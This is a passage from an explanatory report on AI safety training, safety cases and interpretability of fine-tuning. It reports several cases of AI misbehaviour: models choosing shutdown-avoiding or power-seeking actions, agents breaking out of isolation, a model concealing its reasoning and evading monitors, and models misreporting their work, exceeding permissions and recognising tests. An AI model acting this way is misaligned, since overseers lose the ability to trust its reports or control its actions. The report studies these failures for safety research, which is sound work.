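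Tice and colleagues group this work with other studies that found that including some toxic material in pre-training helps models learn to represent bad outputs and ultimately makes them safer. A developer could combine the two approaches by removing instructions for making a weapon, which few users need, while keeping stories about deception that explain why it is wrong.

### How text about AI affects a model

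Pre-training corpora also contain a great deal of text about AI systems, from science fiction to research on how they might deceive people. A model that learns from this text and is then told that it is an AI assistant might behave as the text leads it to expect. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four base models that differed only in what they read about AI:

- One learned from ordinary web text.
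- One learned from the same sources after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, which meant discarding 9.3% of the main pre-training data.
- One received extra documents about AI systems that behaved badly.
- One received extra documents about AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations.

Other language models wrote the extra documents, which included news reports, research papers and stories, and made up about 1% of the training tokens. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other misaligned goal. The extra documents covered the scenarios from articles but not those from textbooks, so that the researchers could test whether the effect carried over to new cases.

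| Text about AI in pre-training | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This fits the argument for keeping harmful material and adding an explanation, because many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. The textbook results also show that the model learned more than the right choices in particular scenarios. But all the scenarios were short questions with two possible answers, and choosing the better one is much easier than behaving well over hours of work with tools.

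All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 4 billion tokens, and a round of preference training with DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pre-trained on ordinary data. The effect of pre-training therefore persisted through this training, and it also persisted through further harmless fine-tuning, but it did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

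The comparison is not entirely fair to fine-tuning, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test scenarios concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest it explains why post-training slightly increased misalignment in the model with good examples. Safety training aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed much of the gap. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning, and they trained only one model for each condition, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

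Extra text about misaligned AI made the base model slightly worse on the article scenarios, but after post-training this model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target a bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned it clearly. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of base-model training, the harm survived post-training. A developer therefore cannot judge pre-training data by its effect on the base model alone.

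Models trained on the good examples scored somewhat lower on tests of ability. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, the average score after post-training fell from 49% to 45% when the examples ran throughout pre-training, and to 47% when they came only near the end. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced it to 48%. Scores on one test of physical common sense fell further, from 66% to 55%, when the examples ran throughout. Tice and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed largely the same, but those scores fell from 53% to 47% in both versions with late examples. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of these drops is due to chance.

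When the good examples are added matters for the fourth premise, that changing the base model is too expensive. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from good examples. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples from the beginning. Most of the benefit therefore did not require training a new base model from scratch.

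Tice and colleagues trained a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. They call this continued pre-training, but it is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and it used fewer tokens than their supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that developers can use documents that describe good behaviour and the reasons for it in a late stage that needs little compute, as well as in full pre-training. Tice and colleagues have released their models, which are useful for studying internal changes because they differ in known ways.

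### Safety training among other safeguards

Developers combine safety training with other safeguards. To limit cybersecurity misuse, OpenAI uses refusals learned in post-training, abuse classifiers, later analysis of suspicious activity, and action against people who misuse its models. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations. Like any probe, these classifiers may need to be checked after each round of fine-tuning.

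The importance of safety training depends on the stage of development. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during training, so it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Alignment becomes more important once people outside the company can use a model, because a model that cannot reach anything is of little use to them.

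Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and most other uses.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many serious cases of misaligned behaviour from Astra as from Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes do so. The drop in flagged cases is therefore evidence of better alignment only if the monitors could detect misaligned behaviour equally well in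 both models, although OpenAI also saw improvements in other alignment tests.

OpenAI has begun to organise these measures into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that the company published on 29 September. Under these guidelines, alignment training is the first line of defence, followed by containment and monitoring. For example, developers should remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, because these reward cheating. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, since training against those graders could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

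OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they are not an argument that a finished model is safe to release.

Developers can also make that judgement by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Such a comparison is practical when models are released in quick succession, but it depends on the earlier assessment being right. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour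 in cybersecurity evaluations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

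The model had improved in other ways. The Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy. A model that works harder to finish a task might also be more willing to exceed its permissions or hide a failure, but OpenAI has not said this was the cause.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further rounds of reinforcement learning. This plan fits the premise that developers can repeat fine-tuning, since OpenAI could discard the unsatisfactory model and keep the pre-training.

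OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then, it had resumed training its most capable models after a pause, with their internet access cut off, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The card has a section on this problem, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception". Inaccurate reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had not fully solved the problem by the next release.

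The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. In early tests it was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted which requests it refuses.

Meanwhile, the model had become more capable of causing harm. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on high-risk requests, which made the model less useful than its predecessor for legitimate security work. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them. OpenAI told users about the omitted obstacles at launch and, Infobae reports, is still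 investigating the cause.

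## What an explanation of fine-tuning would have to show

Tests can measure how a new version of a model behaves differently, such as GPT-6.2 Astra leaving out known obstacles more often, but they don't reveal the cause. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining each version separately doesn't reveal the cause either, because a feature found in the new version may have come from the old one.

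Their own experiment shows that such an analysis can miss features that training suppresses. They fine-tuned several chat models on bad medical advice and used a sparse autoencoder to compare features before and after. In the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, eight of the 20 features that changed most became less active. None of those eight was among the 20 most active features of the fine-tuned model, so someone who examined only that model would probably have overlooked them.

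Comparing two explanations solves this problem but creates another, because fine-tuning changes many things at once and the layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most for the task. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore want an explanation to start from a measured change in behaviour, $\Delta B = B(M_{\text{after}}) - B(M_{\text{before}})$, that exceeds a threshold set in advance, and then connect that change to the particular training that caused it. They list ten requirements, of which five bear most directly on whether an explanation is correct.

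### Five requirements in an invented case

Suppose a chat model recommends urgent care in 90 of 100 medical emergencies, but in only 60 after fine-tuning on a set of medical answers. Researchers suspect that the drop involves a feature that represents urgency.

Researchers need to measure features the same way in both models before they can compare them. With a separate dictionary for each model, the urgency feature could have a strength of 4 before fine-tuning and 2 afterwards, yet contribute exactly as much to the model's activations, because its direction is twice as long in the second dictionary. Using one dictionary for both models helps, but it can introduce errors of its own, as it did in early crosscoders.

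The change in representation also has to be relevant to the change in behaviour. Suppose that, measured properly, the urgency feature falls from 5 to 2 on the 30 prompts where the advice changed, but only from 5 to 4.8 on the others. A feature for informal tone rises from 1 to 3 on all 100 prompts. That rise is a real effect of training, but it does not distinguish the prompts where the advice changed from the rest.

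The result should not depend on incidental choices, such as the wording of the prompts or the random seed. If three training runs all lower urgent-care advice to about 60%, but the urgency feature falls by 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1, the feature cannot be the general explanation.

To test whether the change is specific to this training, the researchers fine-tune a placebo model on the same number of correct medical answers, with the same settings. The first column of numbers in the table shows averages over all 100 prompts, and the other columns show averages over the 30 prompts where the advice changed.

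| Model | Recommends urgent care | Urgency feature | "Wait and see" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Trained on the suspect answers | 60% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Placebo | 90% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The urgency feature falls just as much in the placebo model, but that model's advice is as good as before. The fall therefore cannot explain the worse advice by itself, even though it passed every earlier test. Perhaps any training on medical text makes the model represent urgency differently. The "wait and see" feature is a better candidate because it rose only in the model that gives worse advice.

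The explanation must still pass a causal test. If the researchers set the "wait and see" feature back to 0.2 in the fine-tuned model and urgent-care advice rises from 60% to 84%, they have recovered 24 of the 30 lost points. They should also change some random features by the same amount, to check that not just any disturbance of that size produces the same improvement. Raising the feature in the original model should also make its advice worse.

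Ciaperoni and colleagues' real experiment met some of these requirements better than others. Their smallest model originally recommended urgent care on 29.0% of 93 emergency prompts. Training on bad advice lowered that rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while a placebo model trained on correct advice showed no significant change. Activations diverged most in the last three layers, and this pattern was nearly identical across paraphrased prompts and random seeds. But Li and colleagues also found the largest changes in the last layers after training on quite different tasks, so the location is little evidence of an effect specific to bad medical advice.

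In the causal test, copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at the third-to-last layer raised urgent-care advice by 11.8 points, while doing the same at an early layer had no significant effect. This shows that the harmful change is present in the activations by the third-to-last layer, but not that this layer produced it, because its activations carry the results of every earlier layer. The early layer is also a weak control, since all the later fine-tuned layers remain in place.

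### Several accounts of one change

More than one explanation may pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

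This matters for fine-tuning because the choice of account can decide whether training seems to have added something or removed it. XOR can be written in at least two ways:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

Suppose fine-tuning turns the network into an ordinary OR, which is also true when both inputs are true. On the first reading, training removed a rule that blocked a true output in that case. On the second, it added a rule for that case, which the network had previously left out. Both readings fit the same outputs before and after fine-tuning, so only evidence about the inside of the network could separate them. Méloux and colleagues found that the usual internal tests often fail to do so.

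Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of competing circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only part of the larger networks. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't infer from these experiments how many competing interpretations to expect in them.

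Evidence from small language models suggests that the problem persists. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would report the same circuit for the same model. They should agree if a company is to file the result in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "Aaron and Amber were at home, and Aaron gave a drink to" with the other person's name. Mahale searched for circuits using 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit, and turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and main location.

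Two combinations of settings picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones, and the median pair shared only 4% of its connections. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential setting, lowered the disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, they still disagreed 27% of the time. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the search results are more consistent than chance, but not consistent enough for an audit.

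Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, offer a more reassuring explanation of such differences. Using groups of tokens that differed in rarity, they searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, for the circuit that copies a token from earlier in the text. Although the 75 circuits they found looked specialised for common or rare tokens, connections found with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in models built to use two different mechanisms. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

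Mahale considered this possibility and found that the GPT-2 circuits agreed in function barely more than they would by chance. Both results can be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method, including what counts as a good circuit.

To measure how fine-tuning changes a circuit, researchers also need to know how much repeated searches of the same model differ, a baseline that is easy to leave out. If 35% of a circuit's connections differ before and after training, but two searches of the same model already differ by 30%, most of the apparent change may come from the search. Researchers should repeat the search within each model first, and then test whether each circuit works in the other model.

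### Overlap, missing stages and small models

Overlapping features make it harder to say which one training changed. Suppose a feature for caution has the direction $(1, 0)$ and one for formality has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, so both use the first neuron. If fine-tuning adds 1 to the activation along the caution direction, the reading for formality rises by 0.6, even though training had nothing to do with formality. Resetting the first neuron to undo the change would disturb both features. With thousands of features in the same activation, many small false readings can add up.

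Released models have also been through several stages of post-training, and developers rarely publish the versions in between. Suppose supervised fine-tuning strengthens a refusal feature by 4, preference training weakens it by 3, and reinforcement learning strengthens it by 1. Anyone who compares only the base model with the released one sees a gain of 2 and has no reason to suspect that preference training weakened the feature. Outsiders can't easily make a placebo either, because they would need the earlier checkpoint and the original training settings. Ciaperoni and colleagues accept that outsiders' ability to establish when a change happened and how specific it is depends on what developers disclose.

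Much of the evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Researchers often use OLMo 2, largely because its developers released the data and the intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic and OpenAI have studied features in their own larger models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but outside researchers can't repeat those experiments without the weights. Model size is a further obstacle, as some of the tests that Ciaperoni and colleagues propose already needed noticeably more computing resources at 14 billion weights than at half a billion.

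### Predicting which components will matter

A prediction made before training is a stricter test than an explanation written afterwards, because the explanation can be fitted to what happened. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (August 2026) tried to predict which parts of a model would matter for a task once the model had learned it.

They start with a tiny trial run, training the model for one pass on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. This changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, which shows the direction in which training starts to move. They then estimate how important each neuron or component would become if training went $K$ times as far in that direction:

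$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$E$ is a patching-based importance score like the one Li and colleagues used, and $S$ is the rate at which that score changes with the weights. The formula multiplies the average of the starting and ending rates by the distance, $K$. Suppose one component's score starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.01 per trial-sized step at first and by 0.03 at the end. With $K = 50$, its predicted score is $0.1 + 0.02 \times 50 = 1.1$. Another component starts at 0.6 but grows by only 0.002 per step, so it reaches 0.7 and is overtaken by the first, which looked less important before training. Since nobody knows the right distance, Chen and colleagues average over ten values of $K$.

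They tested the predictions mainly by training only the 20% of weights that ranked highest. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B on true-or-false logic expressions and on multiple-choice arithmetic:

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random selection | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Most important before training | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Most important after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
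| Predicted to become most important | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On logic tasks, choosing the weights that mattered most before training worked no better than choosing weights at random. This supports the earlier finding that a base model that does a task badly may have no useful circuit for it.

The scores are weaker evidence that the predictions were right. The sample arithmetic questions have seven options, so guessing would score about 14%, and training all the weights scored barely higher. That run evidently failed to learn the task, so the table may partly measure how well each selection avoids such failures. Chen and colleagues also compared the predicted circuit directly with the circuit in a fully fine-tuned model. They report that the prediction was a closer match than the circuits from the original model or the trial run.

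The method also assumes that training continues roughly as it started, but Ren's experiment with a wrong label showed that it may not. All the tasks had one-token answers. Even for such a task, knowing which components will matter is far from knowing what they will compute or how the model will behave on requests unlike the training data.

### Tracing a change to the training data

Other researchers predict behaviour from the training data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues studied Dolci, the public post-training data for OLMo 3, in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). For each preference pair, they measured which sparse autoencoder features were more active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They grouped related features and predicted that DPO would make the model express the favoured groups more often.

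They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared the actual changes with the predictions. Predictions about groups of features across the dataset were close, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The $R^2$ was 0.58 for predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

This is one of the best forecasts so far of what a realistic training stage will do, and researchers can make it before running DPO. But Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the forecast mostly shows that a model learns the preferences in its data. That is easier to predict than emergent misalignment.

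The analysis revealed problems that the dataset's creators presumably had not intended. Some pairs favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the model was less resistant to such requests after DPO. Others encouraged it to flatter users who had speculative physics theories, or to add links to answers on sensitive subjects. Nearly all of these links were invented.

To prevent this, Bhalla and colleagues tried several changes to training, including removing examples and subtracting a feature's score $s$ from the reward:

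$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

In the reweighting formula, a reward advantage of 0.2 for unsafe compliance multiplies its odds by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, about 7.4, when $\beta = 0.1$. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for unsafe compliance removes the advantage, and subtracting more lowers the odds below their original value. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this subtraction was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

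It worked less well on narrower behaviours. They tried to prevent four, including the flattery about physics, but only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Questionable fan fiction persisted after they removed matching examples from the preference data, and they later found a much larger group of such examples in the data for the earlier supervised stage. Interventions against one style of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced others too. The cause of a behaviour may thus lie in a different training stage, or may also contribute to behaviours that developers want to keep.

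Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* works backwards from a known harmful behaviour. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them on their own but complied when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

The researchers had both versions answer 150 such requests. They fed the answers to the version from before DPO and subtracted its average activations on the refusals from those on the harmful answers to get a direction for the behaviour. For every preference pair, they likewise subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the behaviour's direction, and suspected the closest matches of causing the behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one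 refused.

They tested the ranking by running DPO again on altered data. Removing the 30,000 most suspect of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 separate prompts. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the four that contributed most to the problem reduced harmful answers by 84%.

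Retraining is much stronger evidence than a ranking alone, because it shows what happens without the suspect data. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, this ranking also worked better than one based on gradients and one by a language model, though those two did better at the smallest number removed. However, over a third of the harmful answers remained after filtering. The experiment also doesn't explain why a formatting instruction makes the difference. It identifies much of the cause in the data but not the mechanism in the network. Patching can identify that mechanism without tracing it to the data, so a full explanation of the change would need both kinds of evidence and a link between them.

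### When a partial explanation is enough

Developers may not need a full explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation has to help people predict or control a model but need not be the only correct one. For example, physicists can describe the same mechanical system in two formally different ways and get the same predictions.

Whether this is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests, and removing suspect data cuts that by 63%, to about 15. That result justifies training on the cleaner data, even if nobody knows which circuit changed, because the retraining experiment tested that exact step. But the model still answers about 15 of the harmful requests, so the result doesn't justify releasing it.

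A partial explanation can also be enough to stop a release. If researchers confirm that a mechanism makes a model deceive its users, that is a reason to hold the model back, even if they understand little else about it. To conclude that a model has no such mechanism, they would have to rule one out everywhere they have not looked. In monitoring, a probe that detects one kind of misbehaviour is likewise useful without a theory of the whole model, provided that developers have other safeguards for what it misses.

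Some people would rely on behavioural tests alone. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that tests can be used to describe a change but not to predict the next one, so a model may pass an audit and fail after a minor update. This criticism is fair, but researchers have so far predicted few changes from explanations either, and the most successful predictions have been for prompts similar to the training data.

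Tests are least adequate where a model could behave well for the wrong reason. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. It may have been responding to the harm in the requests or to the style of the test. Both accounts fit every result, but they imply very different behaviour after release. A developer needs an explanation that distinguishes between them, and Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods are sufficient for failures of this kind, such as deception.
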